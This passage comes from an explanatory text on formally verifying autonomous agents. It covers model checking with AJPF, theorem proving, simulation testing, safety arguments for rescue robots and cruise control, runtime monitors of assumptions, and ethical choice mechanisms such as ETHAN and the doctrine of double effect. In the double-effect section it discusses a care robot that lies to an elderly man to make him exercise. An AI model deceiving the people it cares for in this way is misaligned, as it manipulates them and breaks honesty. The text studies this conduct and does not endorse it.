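The different state counts suggest that the software changed between the two versions. The longest check has the same time, to the second, in both, so Dennis and colleagues probably did not repeat it. None of the changes affects which requirements they proved.

### Other ways to check an agent program

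AJPF offers a strong guarantee about the real program but can handle only small problems. Other techniques make different compromises:

| Technique | What success shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking the program itself (AJPF) | The requirement holds in every run of the real code that the environment model allows | It is slow, and manages only a few percepts and agents |
| Model checking a translated specification (vGOAL with NuSMV) | The requirement holds in every run of the specification | Building the model can take hours |
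| Probabilistic model checking (vGOAL with Storm) | The requirement holds with a certain probability | Engineers need reliable probabilities for every uncertain event |
| Theorem proving | The requirement holds in every case that fits the proof's assumptions, even if there are infinitely many | It usually needs an expert |
| Testing in simulation | No violation occurred in the runs that the engineers tried | It can miss rare situations |

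The vGOAL language gets some of its speed from a narrower model of the world. In the warehouse that Yang and Holvoet describe, three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point and compete for permission to enter each location. Engineers list the possible outcomes of each action. A robot that tries to move, for example, may arrive, make a recoverable docking error, or crash. The model checker considers only these outcomes and the messages between agents, whereas AJPF's environment model can deliver any listed percept after any action. The result therefore doesn't cover any outcome that the engineers left out.

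State explosion still occurs. With one delivery per robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states. With three deliveries per robot, the model had 22,652 states if each robot always used the same pick-up station, and 45,743 if the robots switched between stations.

For larger jobs, Yang and Holvoet suggest looking for errors in smaller ones. Engineers check each robot alone, leaving out repeated deliveries, and then check all the robots together with one delivery each. With three robots and two kinds of delivery, there are eight combinations to check. Yang and Holvoet prove that any error found this way means the full specification is faulty. They don't prove the converse, so finding no errors doesn't show that the full specification is safe.

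Probabilistic model checking could deal with unreliable sensors and motors. For example, Dennis and colleagues hope to prove that an agent has a 97% chance of never believing it is in a bad state if its sensors and its actions are each 98% reliable. The tool Storm can calculate such probabilities. Yang and Holvoet compared it with NuSMV on yes-or-no questions that both could answer. Storm was somewhat slower, taking 36 minutes on the largest model, while NuSMV took 24.

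The calculated probability depends on the numbers engineers enter and on how the translation handles choices. In vGOAL, an action with no stated probability counts as certain to succeed, and the translation then rescales the probabilities of the options in each state so that they add up to 1. If a robot could take either of two such actions, each would get a probability of one half, even if the robot would not actually choose them equally often.

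A high probability of compliance is also too weak for a rule against knowingly causing harm. An agent that obeys the rule with 99% probability may still knowingly choose a harmful option in one run out of a hundred.

Theorem proving can avoid state explosion because a proof doesn't have to go through the states one by one. The language GOAL is a good example because it has a short mathematical definition, which Dennis and colleagues (2011) set out. A GOAL agent has beliefs and goals, and three kinds of step can change them. An action updates the beliefs and removes every goal the agent now believes it has achieved. A "drop" step removes goals, and an "adopt" step adds only goals the agent doesn't believe it has achieved.

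If an agent starts without any goal that it believes it has achieved, it will never have one, because none of the three steps can give it such a goal. This argument holds for every GOAL program, however many beliefs or goals it contains, but the definition does not include percepts. A percept could make the agent believe it has achieved a goal without removing that goal, so a language with percepts would need a fourth case in the proof.

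A requirement such as the rover's would need a longer proof about the rover's own plans. A failed attempt at a proof doesn't produce a counterexample, so the expert may not know whether the requirement is false or they just haven't found the right argument. A proof about a language applies to real software only if the interpreter follows the language's definition. Dennis and colleagues built an interpreter for a variant of GOAL and did not prove it equivalent to the original. AJPF is less exposed to this problem because it runs the interpreter as part of the check.

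Testing in simulation gives a weaker guarantee but can include details such as changing temperatures and the passage of time. Developers often write a second version of the agent for the simulator, so they may learn little from the tests about the version they deploy. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) address this problem by connecting JaKtA, a framework for programming BDI agents, to a simulator called Alchemist, so that the same agent program can run in simulation and in the real world.

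The simulator jumps from one event to the next, so developers must decide how much of the agent's reasoning cycle counts as a single event. If the whole cycle is one event, nothing can change between when the agent senses its surroundings and when it acts. Dennis and colleagues made a similar simplification in their environment model. Baiardi and colleagues use simulated drones to show that a poor choice of event size can give misleading results.

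Even with a realistic simulator, many successful tests can't rule out a rare fault. If a fault appears in one run out of 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The rover's mistake appears only when drums block both routes, which could be very rare in a well-kept store. AJPF would still find it, because it checks all four combinations. Simulation can reveal problems in the sensors and controls, which AJPF leaves out. Dennis and colleagues needed both methods for their satellites because they model checked only the reasoning engine and had to test the complete system separately.

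## From checked decisions to a safety argument for the whole system

AJPF can prove that a search robot keeps looking until it believes it has seen a survivor or visited every square. To prove that the robot really finds the survivor, engineers have to add assumptions about its sensors, its motors and the survivor's movements.

### The rescue deduction

Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the robot will find a person in its grid. "Find" means both that the robot believes it sees a human and that the two really are in the same square. They started from one result that AJPF had proved and added three assumptions. In the table, s stands for any square, ⇔ means "if and only if", and a statement without B is about the world itself.

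| Statement | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot never believes it sees a human, it will at some point believe it is in each square | □¬B human ⇒ ◊B at(s), for every s | Checked with AJPF |
| The sensors are correct | □(B human ⇔ the robot and the human are in the same square) | Assumed |
| The motors are correct | □(B at(s) ⇔ the robot is in s), for every s | Assumed |
| The human stays still | □(the human is in h), for some square h | Assumed |

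The proof has two cases:

1. At some point the robot believes it sees a human. Since the sensors are correct, the two are in the same square, so the robot has found the person.
2. The robot never believes it sees a human. By the AJPF result, it will at some point believe it is in h. Since the motors are correct, it really is in h, and so is the human. Since the sensors are correct, the robot then believes it sees a human, which contradicts the starting point of this case. Case 2 is therefore impossible.

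Dennis and colleagues also had an automatic theorem prover confirm the deduction for a 3 × 3 grid.

The proof fails in case 2 if the human can move. Suppose a survivor at (1,0) crawls into (0,0) after the robot has found that square empty and moved on to (0,1). The robot never returns to a square it has marked as empty, so it searches the other seven squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors worked perfectly, and the AJPF result still holds. But the robot's arrival in a square where the human once was no longer implies that the human is there.

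Both cases need the sensor assumption. Case 1 fails if the robot can mistake a warm pipe for a person, and case 2 fails if it can miss a person under rubble.

Read literally, the motor assumption is too strict. The program records each new position before the robot moves, so the robot briefly believes it is in a square it hasn't reached. The assumption is therefore false in every run in which the robot changes squares, even with perfect motors, and a deduction from a false assumption proves nothing about those runs. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it is in that square then or later, because a stationary human will still be there when the robot arrives. The sensor assumption needs similar care because the robot takes a moment to turn a detection into a belief and must not drive away before it has done so.

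Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general form of a safety argument for systems that combine software with physical machinery. If a guarantee holds for a model of a system, and the assumptions connecting the model to the real system are true, it also holds for the real system. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

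### Joining the searcher to the lifter

The same kind of deduction combines the separate checks of the searching robot and the robot that lifts the rubble. The table shows the three links in the argument, where Bₛ stands for the searcher's beliefs and Bₗ for the lifter's.

| Link | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If the searcher finds someone, it sends a message | □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◊Bₛ sent) | AJPF check of the searcher |
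| Every message arrives | □(Bₛ sent ⇒ ◊Bₗ received) | Assumed |
| If the lifter receives a message, it comes to believe that the person is free | □(Bₗ received ⇒ ◊Bₗ free) | AJPF check of the lifter |

Each formula ends with the condition that begins the next, so together they imply □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◊Bₗ free). Whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, points out that test results don't combine in this way. Even if testers have tried each robot separately, the searcher may leave behind situations in which they didn't test the lifter.

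The conclusion is still only about what the lifter believes. To conclude that the person really is free, engineers would also have to assume that the lifter is right when it believes this. The searcher's formula, as Dennis and colleagues print it, also doesn't specify which coordinates the message must contain. A searcher that always reported the wrong square would satisfy the formula, and the lifter would dig in the wrong place.

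The lifter in this proof concludes that the person is free after it has moved some rubble. Dennis and colleagues also describe a more careful lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensors detect that the person is clear. AJPF cannot prove that this lifter will ever believe the person is free, because in some runs the sensors never detect it. It can prove only that the lifter will form an intention to free the person, unless it already believes they are free. To prove the original conclusion, Dennis and colleagues have to assume that whenever the lifter has this intention, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. The guarantee is weaker for the more careful lifter because its beliefs depend more on what happens in the world.

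### The cruise-control study

In the rescue example, the facts about sensors and motors are simply assumed. The cruise-control agent's rule for when it is safe to accelerate comes from a separate proof about moving cars. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled cars whose positions and speeds change continuously while their controllers make separate decisions to brake or accelerate. They proved that the cars never collide if each follower obeys three rules:

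- It may brake at any time.
- It may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow, but only if it is a safe distance behind the car in front.
- It may stay where it is if it has stopped.

A moving car that is too close therefore has to brake. In slightly changed notation, the distance is safe if

x + v²/(2d) + (a/d + 1)(at²/2 + tv) < X + V²/(2D)

Here x and v are the follower's position and speed, and X and V are the leader's. The follower's greatest acceleration is a, and its longest reaction time is t. Every car can brake with a deceleration of at least d and at most D. The left side is where the follower would stop if it accelerated as hard as possible for the whole reaction time and then braked as weakly as the model allows. The right side is where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible from now on.

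Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with a = 2, d = 5 and D = 8 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of one second. The follower could need 133.4 metres to stop and the leader only 56.25, so the gap must be more than 77 metres.

Loos and colleagues built their proof in stages, from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, and then to a motorway with any number of lanes. The stages matter because locally safe choices can conflict. If two cars merge at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car may receive requests both to slow down and to speed up. The later stages don't depend on the details of the two-car controller, so engineers can substitute any controller proved safe for two cars.

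The agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote follows the safe-distance rule but also has aims of its own. It tries to drive at the speed limit, and a version for several lanes follows the UK Highway Code by keeping left except to overtake. They wanted to know whether these additions could make the agent break the safety rules. AJPF proved

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

and, for the version with lanes, that the car changes lane only if it believes the move is safe. They did not have to repeat any of the work on speeds and stopping distances.

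However, the AJPF proof doesn't establish everything the motion proof requires. The rules of Loos and colleagues require a follower that is too close to brake, whereas the AJPF formula only forbids it to accelerate. A car that kept a steady speed until it hit the car in front would satisfy the formula. The agent has a plan for braking when it stops believing `safe`, but this formula doesn't test that plan. The motion proof also requires the follower to respond within time t, but the AJPF formula contains no deadline.

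The safety argument also depends on `safe` being correct. The preprint by Dennis and colleagues omits the term tv, the distance the follower covers at its original speed while reacting, from the distance formula. This is probably a misprint, but with the numbers above, a gap of 40 metres would count as safe under the shortened formula, although it is almost 40 metres too short. The agent would then accelerate when it was unsafe to do so, and the AJPF proof would still be valid.

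### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Before a machine goes into service, engineers can test its sensors and brakes, but they cannot confirm every assumption about its surroundings. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recommends verifying the software under stated assumptions and then monitoring those assumptions while it runs.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, did this for a later version of the cruise-control agent. They checked the formula

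□(B safe ⇒ □◊(B safe ∨ B braking))

which means that once the car has believed it is safe, it can never permanently stop believing both that it is safe and that it is braking. With every combination of inputs allowed, AJPF explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. They then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and just over eight minutes.

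The time saved is worthwhile only if drivers behave as assumed. Ferrando and colleagues therefore wrote the assumptions once, in a notation for permitted sequences of events, and generated both the environment model for AJPF and the monitor from them. To test the monitor, they changed the agent so that it always obeyed the driver. The formula was then false if drivers could do anything, but still true under the assumptions. In their simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor reported a violation at the moment they accelerated.

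By then the car may have no time to avoid the crash. A monitor is more useful if the assumption fails well before any harm occurs. This monitor also reads the agent's beliefs and actions. If the radar misses a car, both receive the false belief `safe`, and the monitor raises no alarm. Detecting that error requires a second source of information, such as a camera.

Monitors can have faults too. Sokolsky and colleagues note that the software that delivers outside data to a program may change the data's format, so they verify before deployment that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations. Choosing what to monitor is also difficult, particularly when a neural network interprets the camera images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that still guarantees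 the whole system is safe. A monitor that checks this assumption raises no alarm about outputs that the rest of the system can handle.

When an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers what the machine does next. If this happens in testing, Ferrando and colleagues would revise the assumption and repeat the check. If it happens in service, they suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or having the machine work out whether it is still safe. They say some violations are harmless, but leave identifying them to later work. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends repairing the situation or replanning if the agent can recover, and otherwise stopping, restarting or calling for help. A robot must first detect the problem, and *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a program that automatically turns a robot's written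 assumptions into a monitor, as a step towards recovery.

For the two rescue robots, engineers might plan responses like these:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's motors work | A second position sensor disagrees with the recorded square | Correct the position and search again every square marked since the two last agreed |
| The searcher's sensors detect people | It misses a test target at its base | Withdraw the robot and treat its "empty" squares as unsearched |
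| Messages arrive | The lifter does not acknowledge a message | Send it again, then alert an operator |
| The survivor stays still | A rescuer sees movement in an "empty" square | Start the search again |

Engineers also have to show that the fallback response is safe, because it can itself be dangerous. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, model a nuclear inspection robot with a safety controller that slows it down above one radiation level and stops it above a higher one. After stopping, the robot ignores its operator and waits for retrieval. This prevents it from driving into anything, but leaves it where the radiation is high and someone may have to fetch it. For a car on a motorway, stopping in the lane could be worse than continuing.

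### A small safety argument

A safety argument connects all this evidence to a claim about the real machine. Winikoff, drawing on the software engineer Daniel Jackson, recommends making the main claim about the world outside the software. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim should be about the dose the patient receives, not the dose the software calculates.

For the cruise-control car, the main claim could be that it will not hit the car in front on a straight motorway. The table divides this into smaller claims. The proofs exist, but engineers would still have to gather the other evidence.

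| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A follower that obeys the three rules does not hit the car in front | Proof by Loos and colleagues | Real braking may be weaker than d, for example on ice |
| The agent accelerates only if it believes `safe` | AJPF proof by Dennis and colleagues | The environment model may leave out some inputs |
| The agent brakes if it stops believing `safe` | AJPF proof by Ferrando and colleagues, and timing tests | The proof sets no deadline |
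| The belief `safe` is correct | Sensor trials, and verification of the code that calculates the distance | The trials may miss rare conditions |
| The car carries out the agent's commands | Track tests and maintenance records | Parts wear out |
| The assumptions hold on the road | Monitors and a tested fallback | An alarm may come too late |
| These claims cover all the important dangers | Hazard analysis by people who know cars and roads | Nobody may have thought of a particular danger |

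The two AJPF proofs concern slightly different versions of the agent, so engineers would have to repeat both checks on the program they intend to install.

A safety argument also has to change when the machine changes. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that reruns one of their model checkers whenever an engineer edits a requirement, then regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. They also propose monitors that would reopen a claim if an assumption failed or confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95. So far they have built only the part that works before deployment.

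Automatic updating doesn't correct a claim whose wording doesn't match its formula. For example, one requirement is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always switches the robot to its cautious mode, but the printed formula requires only that a warning and the cautious mode coincide at some point, with probability 1. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second could satisfy the formula.

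### What regulators ask for

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published principles for artificial intelligence in nuclear applications. Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise the principles as calling for more assurance as a system's autonomy and the possible consequences of failure increase. The principles also favour separate components with clear boundaries, ways for people to intervene, oversight throughout the system's life, and up-to-date safety documents. Several of these are easier to provide when an agent's beliefs and plans are readable, but the summary includes no specific requirement for a proof about an agent's intentions.

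Road law also compares the machine with a competent person, as Fisher and colleagues did for pilots. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to the vehicle's performance on the road. A proof that its agent never knowingly chooses danger could support the case for authorisation, but the maker would also need evidence about the sensors, the brakes and the traffic.

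Luckcuck suggests installing an "ethical black box" that records a robot's sensor data and internal state. After an accident, investigators could compare what the sensors detected with what the agent believed, and so distinguish a mistake from a knowing choice.

### An agent with false beliefs can pass

Winikoff demonstrates the problem by proving a program correct and then making it fail. The program controls a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and drops it in bins. Winikoff defines a measure of the work remaining:

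M = h/2 + the sum of w over all squares

where h is the amount of rubbish the robot is holding. For each square, w is the amount of rubbish the robot believes is there, or one more than the largest possible amount if the robot doesn't know. Picking up k units lowers the sum by k and raises h/2 by only k/2, so M falls. M also falls when the robot drops rubbish in a bin or examines an unknown square. Moving doesn't change M, but the next step after a move always lowers it. M must therefore reach zero, at which point the robot is holding nothing and believes that every square is clean.

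The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs match the world. If the robot believes there is rubbish in a clean square, it tries to pick it up and gets nothing. Then k is zero, M stops falling, and the robot repeats the action forever. If it believes that a dirty square is clean, M still reaches zero, and the robot finishes with rubbish left on the floor. Winikoff observed both failures when running the program.

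An agent's program cannot show whether the agent's beliefs are true. *Verifying autonomous systems* therefore divides the task into checking that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and analysing how accurate those beliefs are. The second part needs evidence from outside the agent, such as trials that compare its beliefs with independent measurements. Simulation can help to find faults in the rest of the machine. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a simple simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But the realism of a simulated sensor depends on how well its designers model it.

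### An agent with no beliefs about danger can pass too

The cruise-control formula that Ferrando and colleagues checked applies only after the car has believed it is safe. They included this condition because the agent brakes on its own only when it loses the belief `safe`. Suppose someone switches the agent on when the car is already too close to the one in front. The agent never acquires the belief, so it never loses it, and its braking plan never starts. The car won't accelerate, but unless the driver brakes, it may roll into the car in front without violating the formula. Ferrando and colleagues say they would prefer to make the car start in a safe state, but left this out to keep the example simple.

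Engineers can address part of the problem in the agent's own program by adding a plan that brakes whenever the agent starts without believing `safe`. They can also check that the agent forms the right belief when a warning reaches it, as with the rover and the blocked gap.

These checks cover only dangers that someone has listed. If no sensor detects ice and no belief represents it, every formula about ice is either missing or trivially true. Engineers need a hazard analysis of the road and the car to decide which dangers the agent must know about, and they must also show that its sensors can detect them.

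### The requirement may be incomplete

A requirement can be badly chosen even when it seems obvious. Winikoff gives the example of requiring a cleaning robot to eventually make everywhere clean. This is too strong if a blocked path makes part of the area unreachable, and too weak because it allows the robot to take ten years. A fair requirement must also account for the information available to the robot. Winikoff considers requiring success only if some sequence of actions would achieve it, but if a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, a successful sequence exists and the robot has no way of knowing which it is.

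The most important omissions may concern people. Winikoff cites MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers accounted for more than 90%, physical faults for about 4%, and software bugs for no more than 3%. These figures are old, and the proportions may differ for machines that make decisions people used to make. But the rescue robots still report to rescuers, and the car still has a driver who may misunderstand what it is doing.

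Formal methods can help with this if engineers include people in the model. Winikoff describes work by Rushby and colleagues, who modelled both an aircraft's control system and the pilot's understanding of it, then used a model checker to find where the two differed. Someone still had to find out what pilots think the system does, for instance by asking them.

### The interpreter or the checker may be faulty

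AJPF checks the agent's code and its interpreter in Java PathFinder's virtual machine. In service, both will run in a different virtual machine, on a particular operating system and processor. A fault in any of these could change the agent's behaviour, and a fault in AJPF could make it miss a violation.

Winikoff gives a well-known example of how long such an error can survive. Binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle, had a published proof of correctness, but the version in a standard Java library contained a bug for years. The program found the middle by adding the two end positions and dividing by two. In a very long list, the sum exceeded the largest number the program's integer format could hold. The proof assumed this would never happen, which was reasonable when computers had too little memory for such lists.

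Winikoff recommends connecting tests and proofs through a series of comparisons, changing only one thing at a time. For the rubbish robot, Winikoff ran the program from every starting position within set limits, about 36 million of them on a 2 × 2 grid, which took just under 44 minutes. Those runs revealed four kinds of error when the grid had at least one bin. A hundred random tests had found only two of them and a thousand had found all four, so a hundred had been too few. The same kind of exhaustive search on a separate abstract model then showed whether the model and the program failed in the same ways.

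Ferrando and colleagues similarly compared two checks of the cruise-control agent, one using a handwritten environment model and the other using a model generated by their tool. Both checks explored 4,906 states, which suggests that the two models were equivalent. Both also used AJPF, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in AJPF. Engineers can look for such a fault by planting known errors in the agent to see whether AJPF finds them, or by repeating the check with an independent tool.

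## Choosing when every option does harm

To obey the rule against knowingly choosing harm, an agent must choose a harmless option or choose nothing. Choosing nothing was good enough for the rover when drums blocked both of its routes, because a parked rover hurts nobody. An unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel can't park, and if it believes that landing at any site within reach would cause some damage, the rule forbids it to choose any of them. It could comply by flying on until the engine stopped, since the rule doesn't cover omissions.

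Engineers therefore need a further requirement that compares harms. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues observe in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that people already rely on pilots to compare harms and expect them to break the Rules of the Air to save a life.

### Ranking the available plans

Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster built ETHAN, an extension of the agent language Gwendolen for emergencies. They presented a prototype in 2013 and published a journal article on the system in 2016. They assume that the agent's ordinary plans are acceptable, because engineers have already checked them against the Rules of the Air. The additional steps begin when those plans run out:

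1. No ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried them all without achieving its goal.
2. The agent sends its goal and a list of ethical concerns, such as "do not collide with people", to a separate planner.
3. The planner returns new plans, each with a label listing the concerns it might violate.
4. The agent compares the labels using a policy that ranks the concerns by how bad it is to violate them. Each phase of flight has its own policy.
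5. The agent carries out the least bad plan. If that plan fails, it tries the next one.

To compare two plans, the agent starts with the worst violation in each and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If they tie, it compares how many violations each plan has at that rank, and then moves down to the next rank. (The printed definition compares one plan's violations with each other, which must be a misprint.)

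In one of the published cases, the aircraft receives a low-fuel warning and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites, and a higher rank means a worse violation:

| Landing site | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
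| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people has the worst violation, so the agent rejects it. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

The ranks only put the concerns in order. If the agent added them up, it would get 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, and it would still choose the road. But if the road were closed, adding would send the aircraft towards the people. ETHAN would choose the power lines, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh one at rank 5.

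The policy also doesn't account for how large or likely a harm is. A field with one person in it gets the same label as a field with a crowd. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If the policy contained a single concern about killing people, both options would violate it, and ETHAN would treat them as equally bad.

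### The least-bad-option property

The main result about ETHAN, stated by Dennis and Fisher (2018) in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, is that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because all the other available options are worse. Such an agent may still intend something it believes will cause harm, but only if it has no better plan.

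The formulas that Dennis and colleagues checked in the prototype are somewhat weaker than this. They used a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the agent's turns. The legal right turn has already failed, and the planner offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. For each concern c, AJPF proved a formula of the form

□(B concern(c) ⇒ B others_violate(L))

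where L lists concerns at least as serious as c. In words, if the selected plan violates c, then every plan the agent hasn't yet tried violates something in L. AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. Each of the four formulas took between 21 and 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

Such formulas don't test how the agent breaks ties. In the low-fuel case, the road and the power lines each have a violation at rank 4, and the field with people has one at rank 5. An agent that chose the power lines would satisfy every formula of this form, although the road is better. Dennis and colleagues say that further, similar formulas can show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. For the low-fuel case, an engineer could require that the agent never select the power lines while the road is available.

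### A robot that predicts the consequences

ETHAN gets its labels from a planner, but the robot that Alan Winfield and colleagues built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory works out the consequences itself, by simulating its actions in a consequence engine. Winfield and colleagues suggest scoring each outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. If all the actions are equally safe for the human, the robot continues its ordinary task. Otherwise it must choose among the actions least dangerous for the human, so it may bump into someone to stop them falling into a hole.

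In the trials, other small robots played the humans. With one "human", the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. They replaced the laboratory floor with a 5 × 5 grid that has a hole in the centre, and started the robot and two humans along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that the humans stay out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help. They did prove, for each human, that if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that they have fallen in.

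They then used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate how often the humans fall. The first human never does, but the second falls with a probability of 0.71875 because of the robot's first move. Nobody is in danger at that point, so the engine allows any safe square, and the robot takes the one closest to its target, which is always the same far corner. Whenever both humans then move towards the hole together, the hole is between the robot and the second human. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move will leave the robot with no good options later. The robot can choose the least bad action at every step and still fail to save someone it could have saved by starting differently.

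Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine alone, with four unnamed actions and every combination of four possible outcomes for each, 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases in all. Besides the result about humans in holes, they proved that the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if every other action would do the same or would harm a human. This ranking of harms is so strict that the engine would destroy the robot to spare someone a slight bump, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express an exception.

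Unlike ETHAN, the engine adds up the scores for all the humans. With Winfield's numbers, three collisions (12) would count as worse than one fall into the hole (10).

In later work with real robots, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added a planner that can propose rescue moves (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). Without one, an ethical component can only choose among options that the rest of the robot generates, all of which may be bad.

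### The doctrine of double effect

Both of these systems compare outcomes and ignore how the harm comes about. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, allows an agent to cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, expressed the doctrine in a formal model of actions, intentions and causes. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, then built software that applies it. An engineer lists the possible actions, what each would cause, what the agent intends by it, and a positive or negative number for the value of each consequence. The software permits an action if it meets five conditions:

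- The action itself is good or neutral.
- The agent intends no bad consequence.
- The agent intends at least one good consequence.
- No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
- The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

In this model, x causes y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. A bad consequence is a means if it causes a good one. Diverting the trolley meets all five conditions, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five.

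Lindner and colleagues also describe a care robot that falsely tells an elderly man it will go to the junkyard if it can't get him to exercise. He exercises and becomes healthier. His false belief has a value of −1 and his health +5, so a robot that adds up the values is permitted to lie, as is one that ranks health above honesty. The doctrine forbids the lie because the robot uses the man's false belief to improve his health.

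The formal verdicts depend heavily on how "cause" is defined. In another of their examples, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. The software permits this under double effect because that person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard doesn't count as causing their death. Many people would still call it killing.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, support the doctrine with an experiment in which a large number of people made choices that fitted it, whatever their backgrounds. But they cite a study which found that people judge a dilemma differently when the actor is a robot. Their version of the doctrine adds a condition that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation. They left this condition out of the formal version because the reasoning it needs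 is currently too hard to compute.

### A fire at night

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a case in which double effect gave a plainly bad answer. They were developing a smart home that should get people out in a fire. At night, people can't find their way out unless the home also turns on the lights. Safety has a value of 10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity.

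| What the home does | Are people left in danger? | Does it use electricity for the lights? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No |
| Turns on the lights | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts an evacuation in the dark | Yes | No |
| Turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation | No | Yes |

A ranking like ETHAN's, which treats danger to people as worse than wasted electricity, selects the last row. Double effect forbids that action. The lights have a negative value, and people reach safety only because the lights are on, so the home would be using something bad as a means to something good. Double effect also forbids the other actions, since none of them does any good. Like the aircraft at the start, the home has a rule that forbids everything it could do.

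The researchers who built the system couldn't agree on how to resolve this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect and leaves the means neutral. This isn't quite enough in the simplified model they print. The only good consequence there is that people are safe, but the home intends that they leave the house, which has no listed value. An engineer would also have to list safety as something the home intends.

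The ranking gives the better answer in the fire case, and some people will prefer the doctrine's answer about the lying robot. Bentzen suggests using different principles in different settings. Most civilian robots would follow a strict principle of making nobody worse off, while robots in disasters or war could follow double effect or, in very rare cases, add up the consequences. Bentzen acknowledges that it is difficult to draw exact boundaries between settings.

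### Who sets the ranking

An ETHAN agent chooses its actions but not its policy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) identifies a machine's designers, users and regulators as the groups with a stake in how it behaves. They may well want different rankings. For the aircraft cases, Dennis and colleagues consulted a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

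Even a small group can struggle to rank harms consistently. The general policy in the ETHAN paper ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the policies for particular situations rank it as the least serious harm.

The program listing for another case contains a more dangerous reversal. The aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards an aircraft with people aboard. In the text, hitting the other aircraft has the worst rank, 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 1. The listing swaps these numbers. An agent that followed the listing and treated 4 as worst would drive straight at the other aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the listing is probably a misprint. But if a real policy contained this mistake, a proof that the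 agent follows its policy would still succeed.

If users set the priorities, those priorities can change after the original check. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues let a smart home switch between settings, such as one for the evening, when residents need to see, and one for the night, when they don't. Users may write some of these settings while the home is running, so Dennis and colleagues use model checking to confirm that the home upholds certain key values in every setting.

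### Whether the labels are correct

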